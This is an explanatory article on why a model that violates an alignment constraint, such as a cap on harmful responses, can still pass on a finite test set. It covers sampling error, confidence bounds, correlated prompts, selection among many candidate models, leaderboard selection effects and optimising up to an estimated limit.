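# Why a model that violates an alignment constraint can still pass on a finite dataset

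## The constraint, its estimate, and how one model can pass by chance

An alignment constraint is a limit on a measurable undesirable behaviour in a machine-learning model, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful. The limit applies to everything the model will do in use, but developers can measure only a finite set of examples, so they judge compliance from an estimate that has random error. A model can therefore meet the limit on those examples and break it in use, even if it isn't deceptive and conditions haven't changed since the test.

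Here, "aligned" means only that a model satisfies the stated constraint. Whether the constraint captures what people care about is a separate and harder question, and even a perfect answer to it would not remove the statistical problem.

The simplest case is a single model that nobody chose for its score. Even then, chance alone can produce a wrong verdict, and with a few hundred test prompts it does so fairly often. Developers more often compare many models, or train one until its scores look good. Both practices favour errors that make a model look better than it is, so a wrong verdict becomes more likely.

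### The true quantity and the measured one

θ (theta) denotes one model with all its parameters set, such as a language model with its final weights or a formula that predicts students' grades. The *true distribution* is the probability distribution that the data come from and that developers intend to judge the model on. For a chatbot, it covers the prompts that users will send and the randomness in the chatbot's answers. A dataset D is a finite sample from that distribution.

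The *constraint function* g(θ) is the measure of undesirable behaviour over the whole distribution, minus the limit. The constraint holds when g(θ) ≤ 0. The *sample estimate* ĝ(θ, D) is the same quantity computed on the dataset D.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) states the problem in these terms and asks for learning algorithms that rarely return a model with g(θ) above 0. Its experiments, which include grade prediction and simulated insulin dosing, compare such algorithms with standard ones that don't guarantee this.

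A cap on harmful responses is the easiest constraint to write down. Suppose the limit is 1%. Then

g(θ) = Pr(the model's response is harmful) − 0.01.

To estimate it, developers draw n prompts at random, collect one response to each, and count the harmful ones. This assumes for now that they label every response correctly. If 4 responses out of 300 are harmful, the observed rate is 1.33% and ĝ(θ, D) = +0.0033, so the model appears to break the limit. With 3 out of 300, ĝ(θ, D) is exactly 0 and the model appears to comply.

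The other example comes from the grade-prediction experiment. Thomas and colleagues used data on 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grade point averages from entrance-exam scores, and wanted a model that did not systematically flatter one sex. They took the mean prediction error for each group, which is the mean predicted grade minus the mean observed grade, and capped the difference between the groups at 0.05 grade points:

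g(θ) = | E[prediction − grade, for men] − E[prediction − grade, for women] | − 0.05,

where E denotes the average over the true distribution. This constraint allows a model to predict higher grades for women if women do in fact earn higher grades. It forbids only errors that lean one way for men and another way for women.

In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, g(θ) is by definition the expected value of ĝ(θ, D), its average over all the datasets that chance could have produced. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, and the UMass Amherst tutorial on these algorithms asks users to supply unbiased estimates. The absolute value in the grade example is a minor problem because noise tends to increase the absolute difference in a sample. One can avoid this by splitting the cap into two constraints, one limiting how far the men's error exceeds the women's and one limiting the reverse,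 and estimating each difference without the absolute value.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over all possible datasets, but it can still be wrong on nearly every one of them, and the developers have only one.

### Four combinations of truth and appearance

A model either satisfies or violates the constraint, and on a given dataset it appears to do one or the other.

| | Appears compliant: ĝ(θ, D) ≤ 0 | Appears to violate: ĝ(θ, D) > 0 |
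|---|---|---|
| **Complies in truth: g(θ) ≤ 0** | True pass | False alarm |
| **Violates in truth: g(θ) > 0** | False pass | Detected violation |

A *false pass* is a model with g(θ) above 0 that meets the criterion the developers applied to the data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint of the same work, describes an extreme case in which a model shows zero discrimination between the groups on the available data but a large amount on new data.

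In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat the certification of a language model as a hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that the model's failure rate is too high, and developers certify the model only if the data give them strong enough grounds to reject that assumption. Certifying an unreliable model is then a type I error, and turning away a reliable one is a type II error. Because a false pass can put an unsafe model into use, while a false alarm holds back a useful one, Feng and colleagues first keep the probability of a type I error below a chosen level and only then try to make type II errors rare.

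The table above uses the naive criterion, under which a model passes if its estimate looks acceptable. Developers can use a stricter criterion, such as the safety test that Thomas and colleagues run on fresh data, which produces fewer false passes but more false alarms. The naive criterion is still the natural place to start because people apply it when they compare a benchmark score with a limit.

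### Sampling error for one fixed model

Suppose the developers chose one model before anyone drew the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, whose average score is what the evaluation aims to estimate. This is an idealisation, since people who build test sets mostly write or collect their prompts rather than sampling them at random. But it gives "the true rate" a precise meaning and lets us calculate how often the naive criterion goes wrong.

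If the model gives harmful responses at a true rate p, each independent prompt works like the toss of a heavily biased coin. Over many repeated datasets of n prompts, the observed rate would scatter around p with a standard deviation of

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 2% and n = 300, the standard error is 0.81 percentage points. It is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts (1,200 here), and 3,000 prompts reduce it only to 0.26 points.

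Now take the limit of 1% and a model whose true rate is 2%, twice what the constraint allows. On 300 prompts one expects 6 violations. The model appears compliant if it shows 3 or fewer. The probability of exactly k violations is

C(300, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(300, k) counts the ways to place k violations among 300 prompts. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 0.23%, 1.43%, 4.36% and 8.83%, and the sum is about 14.9%. Roughly one time in seven, a model that breaks the limit by a factor of two looks fine.

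With 3,000 prompts, the same model may show up to 30 violations and still appear compliant, but the expected number is now 60. The probability of 30 or fewer is about 0.0012%, or roughly 1 in 80,000. The limit is one percentage point below the true rate at both dataset sizes. That gap is only 1.2 standard errors at 300 prompts, so the model can easily pass by chance, but it is 3.9 standard errors at 3,000, which makes a chance pass very unlikely.

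The chance of passing depends on the true violation rate as well as the sample size. On 300 prompts, a model with a true rate of 1.5% appears compliant 34% of the time, compared with 2.0% of the time at a true rate of 3% and 0.2% at 4%. So with a sample of this size, a single fixed model that moderately violates the constraint can pass by chance, but one that grossly violates it very seldom does. A compliant model can also fail by chance. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, comfortably within the limit, shows 4 or more violations 6.5% of the time, which raises a false alarm.

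The same reasoning applies to measures that aren't rates, such as the gap in the grade constraint. Suppose, for illustration, that individual prediction errors have a standard deviation of half a grade point and the sample holds 200 men and 200 women. The standard error of the difference between the two group means is then √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, which equals the limit. If the errors in the means are normally distributed, a model with a true gap of 0.10, again twice the limit, would show a gap of 0.05 or less about 15.7% of the time. With 2,000 students in each group, the chance falls below 0.1%.

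### Hoeffding's inequality

The calculation above used the true rate, which the developers do not have. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance of a large error without it. For n independent observations that all lie between a and b, and for any margin t > 0,

Pr( ĝ(θ, D) ≤ g(θ) − t ) ≤ exp( −2nt² / (b − a)² ).

The left side is the probability that the estimate makes the model look better than it is by t or more. For responses that score either 0 or 1, the right side is exp(−2nt²). The bound holds for every sample size and every distribution of the observations within the range, without relying on a normal approximation, but it requires θ to be fixed before anyone looks at D.

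For a fixed margin the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. One can also turn it round and ask what margin holds with a given confidence. If δ is the tolerable chance of a larger error, the margin is

t = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

and the square root of n is back. Greater confidence is fairly cheap: going from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more data. A smaller margin is dear, since cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data.

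Because the bound is so general, it can be very loose. The table gives the exact chance that the model with a true rate of 2% passes a limit of 1%, next to the bound from Hoeffding's inequality with t = 0.01.

| Prompts | Most violations that still pass | Standard error (percentage points) | Exact chance of a false pass | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.81 | 14.9% | 94% |
| 600 | 6 | 0.57 | 4.4% | 89% |
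| 1,000 | 10 | 0.44 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.26 | 0.001% | 55% |

The Hoeffding bound falls to 5% only at about 15,000 prompts, whereas the exact probability is already below 5% at 600. The bound is this loose because it must also hold in the worst case, a behaviour that occurs half the time, where the variance of a single observation is 0.25. At a true rate of 2%, the variance is 0.0196, about a thirteenth as large. For rare violations, Hoeffding's inequality is therefore useful mainly as a proof that error must shrink with data. Developers who count violations do much better with methods that use the binomial distribution directly.

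### Error bars on small evaluations

The usual way to report sampling error is a 95% interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed rate used in place of p in the standard error formula. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it for language-model evaluations in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many current benchmarks are too small for it. They simulated tests in which they knew the true rate and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

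Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly between 0 and 1. But an alignment constraint usually concerns rates close to 0, where the recipe's coverage is worse. For a true rate of 2% and 100 prompts, direct calculation gives a coverage of about 87%, mainly because such a model shows no violations 13% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero.

With 300 prompts, coverage is 93.2%, close to the intended 95%, but the misses are mostly on one side. A 95% interval should fall entirely below the true value 2.5% of the time. For the 2% model it does so 6.0% of the time, and a violating model looks safest on those datasets.

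In the example's borderline pass, three violations in 300 give an interval from −0.13% to 2.13%, even though a violation rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0.34% to 2.90%. Both the original interval and the Wilson interval include 2%, so the observed rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of twice the limit. Readers can't see this if the report gives only "1.0%, limit 1%".

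Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than it seems, since both would accept the normal approximation on a test with thousands of questions and a middling score. For a constraint on rare behaviour, the number of violations is a better guide to whether the approximation will hold than the number of prompts. At a 1% violation rate, a thousand prompts yield only about ten violations.

### No violations at all

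A clean record tempts people to report a rate of zero. The useful question is how high the true rate could be without making a clean record surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. This is a 95% *upper confidence bound*: a number calculated from the data that lies above the true value with probability at least 95%, whatever the true value is. The probability refers to the procedure over repeated datasets. It is not the probability that this particular model complies.

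With 300 prompts and no violations, the bound is 0.99%, just under the limit in the running example. At this confidence, supporting a 1% limit takes at least 299 prompts with no violations, and supporting a 0.01% limit takes about 30,000.

The same logic applies when some violations occur, and the upper bound rises quickly with their number. Three violations in 300 give an exact 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. Models with three violations and with none both pass under the naive criterion, though the data support very different claims about them. The model with a true violation rate of 2% shows three or fewer violations 14.9% of the time and none only 0.23% of the time.

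### Why related prompts count for less

All these figures assume independent prompts, but the prompts in test sets are often related. An author may write one tricky request and then reword it ten times, or attach several questions to one document. A model that handles one rewording badly will probably handle the others badly too, so the tenth adds little information to the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of m prompts it is approximately

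1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a group. When ρ is 0 the prompts in a group are no more alike than any others, and when ρ is 1 they all succeed or fail together. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of 30 templates with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5. The test is then about as precise as one with 55 independent prompts, and the standard error for the 2% model rises from 0.81 to 1.9 percentage points.

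In the extreme case, ρ is 1, so 2% of templates cause a violation on every variant and the rest never do. A single bad template produces ten violations, so the model passes only if none of the 30 templates is bad. The chance of that is 0.98³⁰, or 54.5%. With the same number of independent prompts, the model would pass only one time in seven. If the test finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is also higher, at 9.5% for 30 templates compared with 0.99% for 300 independent prompts.

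On real benchmarks, the effect of grouping on the standard error varies widely and can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without allowing for grouping. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was 1.34, about three times the naive 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the naive one.

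Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested models on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu kept the number of problems at a hundred and varied only the number of templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with a hundred templates and 9.2 with ten. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed about equally wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The estimated ρ was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the repository explained only about 3% of the variance for a typical system, and drawing the tasks from fewer repositories had a much smaller effect.

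These benchmarks all measure skill, so developers would have to estimate on their own prompts how strongly harmful responses cluster by template. Rewordings of a single attack, though, look more like GSM-Symbolic's templates than like tasks that only share a repository.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly raises a similar problem. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. If every prompt carries the same 2% chance of a harmful response, then 300 prompts with ten samples each are as informative as 3,000 prompts sampled once. If 2% of prompts always produce harm and the others never do, the extra samples add no information. Real models fall in between, so an analyst who treats all 3,000 responses as independent will overstate the precision. This mistake seems to be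 common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

The standard fix is a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation within groups from the test data, but it needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu found that when the problems came from ten templates, 95% intervals from a related method, which resamples whole templates, contained the true value 85% of the time. The equivalent method for software tasks had zero coverage when every task came from one repository. Estimating ρ beforehand, from other questions or other systems' results, and widening the simple interval to match brought coverage back to 93–98% for ordinary accuracy scores.

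If no response violates the limit, every score in the test is identical, so the clustered standard error is zero, just like the naive one. The developers then have to take a value of ρ from outside the test or, more cautiously, use the number of templates instead of the number of prompts as n in the 3/n rule.

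## How choosing among many models favours lucky errors

A model whose violation rate is twice the 1% limit passes a 300-prompt test about one time in seven if nobody picked it for its score. But developers usually compare training recipes, system prompts and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) and keep the version that looks best. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen version is too favourable on average.

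### Where the bias comes from

Each model's estimate is the truth plus an error:

ĝ(θ, D) = g(θ) + error.

For a model fixed in advance, the error averages out to zero. This changes when developers test several models on the data and keep the one with the lowest ĝ. A model can have a low ĝ because its g is low or because its error is negative, and the developers can't tell which. Choosing the lowest ĝ therefore favours models with a low g, as intended, but also models with negative errors. This second tendency is the *selection effect*. If all the models have the same g, the developers will choose the one with the most negative error.

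The bias doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. The lowest estimate in the group can't be higher than the estimate for the model with the lowest true g, so on average it is no higher than the lowest true g. The winner's true g can't be lower than the lowest true g. So on average the winner's estimate is at or below its true g, and it is strictly below unless the model with the lowest true g also has the lowest estimate on every possible dataset.

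The bias grows with the number of models. Suppose that k models have the same true g and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error. The lowest estimate then lies below the truth by an average of 0.56 standard errors for k = 2, 1.54 for k = 10, 2.51 for k = 100 and 3.24 for k = 1,000. The growth slows as models are added, so going from ten models to a thousand only about doubles the bias.

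If a model has a true violation rate of 2% and is tested on 300 prompts, the standard error of its observed rate is 0.81 percentage points. For the best of ten such models, the normal approximation predicts an observed rate of about 0.75%, which is under the 1% limit. The exact figure is a little higher because violations come in whole numbers and can't go below zero. The best of ten has 2.6 violations on average (0.87%), compared with 6 for a single model, and the best of a hundred has about one.

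### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens whenever people choose the option with the best estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) states the general result for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest. In its simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler suggest that repeated disappointments like this may be one reason decision makers distrust analysts. The same mathematics applies to an alignment constraint, with the sign reversed because developers look for a low value.

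The optimizer's curse is mildest when one option is clearly better than the rest, because then it wins whatever the errors are. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the simulated figures but kept this conclusion. With two models and independent normal errors, the winner's expected bias is 0.56 standard errors if the models are equally good, 0.21 if their true values are two standard errors apart, and 0.06 if they are three apart. Variants of one language model often differ by much less than that, and a small test makes the standard error large, so the bias is often near the top of this range.

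Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which move it towards the value expected before seeing the data. Suppose past experience suggests that models of a certain kind have true violation rates centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. One of them shows 1% on 300 prompts, a sample size that gives a standard error of about 0.81 points when the true rate is 2%. With normal distributions, the weight on the observation is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.81²), or about 28%, so the adjusted estimate is 1.7% and the model no longer appears to pass. The adjustment is only as good as the prior belief, and developers who expected too much of their models would adjust too little.

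### Twenty models and one limit

Suppose that 20 candidate models all have a true violation rate of 2%, the limit is 1%, and developers test each model on its own 300 prompts, so that the errors are independent. Each model passes with probability 14.9%. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.851²⁰, or 4%, so there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. On average, about three do. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*, in which a test that rarely goes wrong on one case will probably go wrong at least once over many. A team that kept producing variants like these until one passed would need about seven attempts on average.

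In that example there was no compliant model to choose. Even when the pool includes some, developers may still be likely to release a violating model if compliance makes models less useful. Suppose that ten of the 20 models have a true violation rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, and ten have a rate of 2%. The violating models are all more useful, perhaps because they refuse fewer requests. If the developers release the most useful model that passes, they choose a compliant one only when all ten violating models fail the test. That happens 20% of the time, so they release a violating model the other 80%.

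The choice by usefulness does most of the harm here. On average about 9.4 compliant models and 1.5 violating ones pass, so picking at random among the models that passed would give a violator only about 13% of the time. If the developers instead took the model with the fewest violations, breaking ties at random, they would end up with a violator about 1% of the time. Their estimate would still be too rosy, since the winner would usually show no violations at all despite a true rate of 0.5%, but the model would be fine. Usefulness steers the choice towards violators, and the only violators still available after the test are those with lucky errors. (Optimisation can also push models right up to the edge of a limit, which makes matters worse.)

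### Shared prompts and similar models

The 96% and 80% figures assume independent errors, but developers usually run every candidate on the same prompts, and the candidates are often closely related. If the sample happens to contain few difficult prompts, all the models look better than they are.

In a simple description, each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If every pair of models has error correlation ρ, the expected lowest error is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, because a shared error moves all the scores together and gives no model an advantage. For two models that each violate the limit on 2% of prompts, a correlation of 0.5 means that when one violates the limit on a prompt, the other also does so about half the time.

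The table gives the chance that at least one violating model passes. The correlated figures use a normal approximation, set so that a single model still passes 14.9% of the time.

| Violating models, each with a true rate of 2% | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 52% | 28% |
| 20 | 96% | 63% | 32% |

In the mixed group of 20, the chance of releasing a violator is the chance that any of the ten violators passes, so correlation lowers it from 80% to 52% or 28%. On average, three out of 20 violators still pass, but their passes are concentrated on fewer datasets. At a correlation of 0.9, none of the 20 passes on about two datasets in three, while many pass at once on an unusually easy dataset.

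In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how correlated real models are, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Across 12 families of sibling models, the average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 between models from different providers. They also calculated how large a lead over a rival has to be when the provider may have picked the best of 27 siblings. The required lead was the same as for the best of between 5 and 19 independent models, depending on the correlation they assumed, so correlation between siblings reduces the effect of selection but does not remove it.

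Yang and Chen also found that the correlation depends heavily on the score used. In a family of small models that they fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.90 across all individual questions but only 0.46 on the score used for ranking. The ranking score gave equal weight to a benchmark with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the sampling variance, and the models agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation on the ranking score rose to 0.92, so the unit of sampling also matters. An average over the family can mislead too, because one variant that differs from the others adds another real chance of selecting a lucky score.

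These correlations are in accuracy, not in harmful behaviour. Two related chatbots could answer nearly every prompt alike but violate the constraint on different rare prompts, so their violation counts would be much less correlated than their answers. Developers would have to measure the correlation between violations to claim that their 20 candidates count as only five independent ones.

### Confidence in each model separately

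An obvious response is to demand more than ĝ ≤ 0. Developers could require 95% confidence that a model complies before they consider it at all. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. Let Θ be the set of candidate models and |Θ| the number of models in it. The proposed rule lets an algorithm return the best-performing model among those that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues object that the set of permitted models then depends on random data, which is an odd way to express a fixed goal. Their more serious objection is that the algorithm can return a violating model with probability as high as

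min{1, δ|Θ|}.

For any one violating model, the probability that the data wrongly support it is at most δ. The algorithm can return a violating model only if the data wrongly support at least one such model. By Boole's inequality, the probability of this is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most δ times the number of models in Θ. With δ = 5% and 20 models, this bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

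In the running example of 300 prompts, a model's 95% upper confidence bound falls below 1% only if the model shows no violations. A model with a true violation rate just above 1% passes this strict rule 4.9% of the time, consistent with the 95% confidence level. If 20 such models are tested and their errors are independent, at least one passes 63% of the time. The strict rule works much better against models with higher violation rates. A model with a true rate of 2% passes only 0.23% of the time, so at least one of 20 passes in under 5% of cases, compared with 96% under the naive criterion.

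The risk reaches the full δ|Θ| only in the worst case. Every candidate must violate the constraint, and each must pass with probability exactly δ, which generally means that it sits right at the limit. No two candidates can pass on the same dataset. For example, suppose all possible datasets are divided into 20 equal slices, and each of 20 violators passes only on its own slice. On any dataset, exactly one violator passes, and the algorithm returns it. Independent errors sometimes overlap, which is why the figure above is 63% and not close to 100%. If the 20 models were identical, they would all pass on the same datasets, and the risk would stay at about 5%. Compliant candidates reduce the risk further, but only if the algorithm sometimes prefers them.

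Still, developers seldom know which of these situations they are in, so they can't assume they are far from the worst case. If they know how many models they tested, they can restore the guarantee by dividing δ by that number, which is the simplest correction for multiple tests. Thomas and colleagues instead require that the algorithm as a whole return a violator with probability at most δ, however many models it considers.

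### When there are infinitely many candidates

Training doesn't choose from a list of 20 models. It adjusts numerical parameters that can take any value in a range, so |Θ| is effectively infinite and δ|Θ| is useless. Learning theorists get round this by bounding the largest error anywhere in the class. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(θ) ≤ ĝ(θ, D) + t for every θ in Θ at once.

Then the true value of the chosen θ exceeds its estimate by at most t, however it was chosen. This kind of result is called *uniform convergence* because the estimates for all models in the class approach their true values together as the data grow.

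For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and Boole's inequality together give the margin

t = √( ln(|Θ|/δ) / 2n ).

The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. With 300 prompts and δ = 5%, it is 7.1 percentage points for one model, 10.0 for 20 and 16.7 for a million. Going from one candidate to a million therefore multiplies the margin by only about 2.4. But even the margin for a single model is seven times the 1% limit, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare violations.

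For an infinite class, one counts distinct behaviours on the data instead of models. Take a chatbot with a filter that blocks any prompt whose risk score is above some cutoff. The cutoff can be any real number, so there are infinitely many versions of the system. On 300 prompts, though, moving the cutoff changes nothing until it crosses the score of one of the prompts, so at most 301 versions can be told apart. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a general theory on this idea in 1971. Their proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only behaviour on 2n prompts matters. If the class can produce at most m(2n) different patterns of violations on 2n prompts, a standard version of the result gives

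t = √( (8/n) × ln( 4m(2n)/δ ) ).

For the filter, m(600) is 601, and the margin at 300 prompts is 54 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 1.5 million prompts. Sharper results exist for families as simple as this one, but the general formula shows that uniform convergence requires the logarithm of the number of patterns to grow more slowly than n. It does for the filter, where the number of patterns grows in proportion to n. If a class can produce every possible pattern on any sample, the logarithm grows as fast as n and the margin never shrinks. Large neural networks come close to this on datasets of ordinary size, since they can fit even random labels, and bounds of this type are usually too loose to be useful for them.

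The real errors may be much smaller. Like δ|Θ|, a uniform bound covers the unluckiest possible choice of model, which training may not make. To find out how much selection distorts scores in practice, we have to look at cases where people chose among real models.

### What selection does to leaderboard scores

Leaderboards are the best-studied case. They rank models by skill rather than by violations, so lucky errors raise a score instead of lowering it, but the selection effect is the same. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this effect inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After they adjusted for the subsets' smaller size, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86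 percentage points. The largest figure came from a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models, and the smallest from one with 988 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 programming tasks and 173 models, the estimate was 0.9 points, larger than 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score during 2025.

Xu and colleagues also checked this directly by splitting each benchmark in half, picking the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and their correction cut this to 0.73. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the 2.38 overstates the inflation on the published leaderboards. But they didn't use the second half to choose the model, so the difference is hard to explain except by selection.

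*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines a leaderboard whose readers couldn't see how many models were competing. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million of these battles, involving 243 models from 42 providers, with a sample they collected from the site between January and March 2025. The sample revealed anonymous models that providers were testing in private. Meta had 27 of them shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Providers could see the private scores and publish only the variant they preferred. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants and then published one, which ranked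 second.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating a provider that submits many variants and keeps the best. The size of the simulated gain is unclear, because the paper's text reports about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary of the same section reports about 100 points from only 10. Their experiment on the real site is more informative. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

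LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores spread. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences in quality between variants with random error in their scores. The note is right that these need separating. If one variant really is better, picking it introduces no bias, and benchmarks are partly meant to help providers find it. Only random error can produce a false winner or, for a constraint, a false pass. LMArena's own simulation, which used identical variants, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

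LMArena also replies that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so that their scores differed by no more than normal noise. This is true, but it doesn't count against Singh and colleagues, because normal noise is exactly what selection exploits. Their intervals were roughly ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which one would expect from a test with four or five times as many votes. So the two sides' evidence on random error is fairly consistent, and most of the remaining disagreement is about how many votes a private test collects. (Different users vote on different variants, so their errors should be closer to independent than on a fixed set of prompts.)

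LMArena's best argument is that the bias fades once the chosen model is public, because new users keep voting on it. Those votes played no part in the choice, so they aren't biased towards the winner. But if the score pools old and new votes, the bias fades gradually, and about half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old ones. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still allows providers to test several variants before a release, but marks the released model's score as preliminary until there are enough new votes. A fixed set of 300 test prompts gets no new data, so the winner's lucky error stays in its score until someone draws new prompts.

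## Why optimising up to an estimated limit produces violations

The selection effect needs several candidates with different errors, but a team can have a worse problem when it adjusts just one setting of one model. If it raises that setting until the estimated harm reaches the limit, the true harm will exceed the limit about half the time, however much data the team collects.

### Binding constraints

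A *binding constraint* is a limit that the best permitted model reaches exactly, because exceeding it would improve the objective. A cap on harmful answers often binds, because an assistant that answers more doubtful requests helps more people but also causes more harm. A cap on spelling mistakes wouldn't bind, since a chatbot gains nothing by making more of them.

Suppose an assistant receives borderline requests, such as questions about drug doses, most of them innocent. It answers a random fraction θ of them and refuses the rest. Each answer is harmful with probability h, which the developers don't know. They want at most 2% of borderline requests to end in a harmful answer, so

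g(θ) = θh − 0.02.

The assistant becomes more useful as θ rises, so the developers want the largest θ that the limit allows, which is 0.02/h. To estimate h, they label 200 answers and find that 16, or 8%, are harmful. The optimiser (whatever procedure sets θ) therefore picks θ = 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, which makes estimated harm exactly 2%. But if h is really 10%, true harm is 2.5%, and the largest θ within the limit is 0.20.

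When h is 10%, a sample of 200 answers contains 16 or fewer harmful ones about 21% of the time, so the developers weren't especially unlucky. Even 19 harmful answers, one fewer than expected, would have led to a small violation (θ = 0.21 and true harm of 2.1%).

If h were only 1.5%, the assistant could answer every request and stay within the limit, so even a misleading sample couldn't produce a violation.

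### Frequency and size of violations

Let θ* be the largest setting that truly complies, which is 0.20 in the example. Estimated harm rises with θ, so the optimiser goes past θ* exactly when θ* appears to have room to spare, that is, when ĝ(θ*, D) is below 0. But g(θ*) is 0, so ĝ(θ*, D) consists of nothing but estimation error. Therefore

Pr(violation) = Pr( ĝ(θ*, D) < 0 ) = Pr(the error at θ* is negative).

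θ* doesn't depend on the data, so there is no selection effect here. If the error is symmetric around zero, it is negative half the time. The sample size n appears nowhere in this argument.

The sample size n does affect how large the violations are. True harm at the chosen setting is 0.02 × h/ĥ, where ĥ is the estimate of h. The excess over the limit is therefore roughly proportional to the error in ĥ and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The table shows both effects for h = 10%.

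| Labelled answers | Standard error of ĥ (percentage points) | Chance of a violation | True harm if ĥ is one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 46.5% | 2.54% |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 48.9% | 2.14% |
| 20,000 | 0.21 | 49.7% | 2.04% |

The chance is slightly under half because the sample sometimes shows exactly 10%, and true harm is then exactly 2%. Such ties become rarer as the sample grows, so violations become a little more frequent.

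A fixed model with twice the permitted violation rate almost never passed on 3,000 prompts, because the estimation error shrank as the dataset grew while the gap between the model's true violation rate and the limit stayed the same. Here the optimiser pushes the model's estimated violation rate up to the limit, so the gap shrinks along with the error.

An excess of 0.04 points may not matter if someone picked 2% as a round number. It matters more if the limit has legal force, or if the developers have promised to return a violating model with probability at most δ, since that promise limits how often they return a violating model, regardless of the size of the violation.

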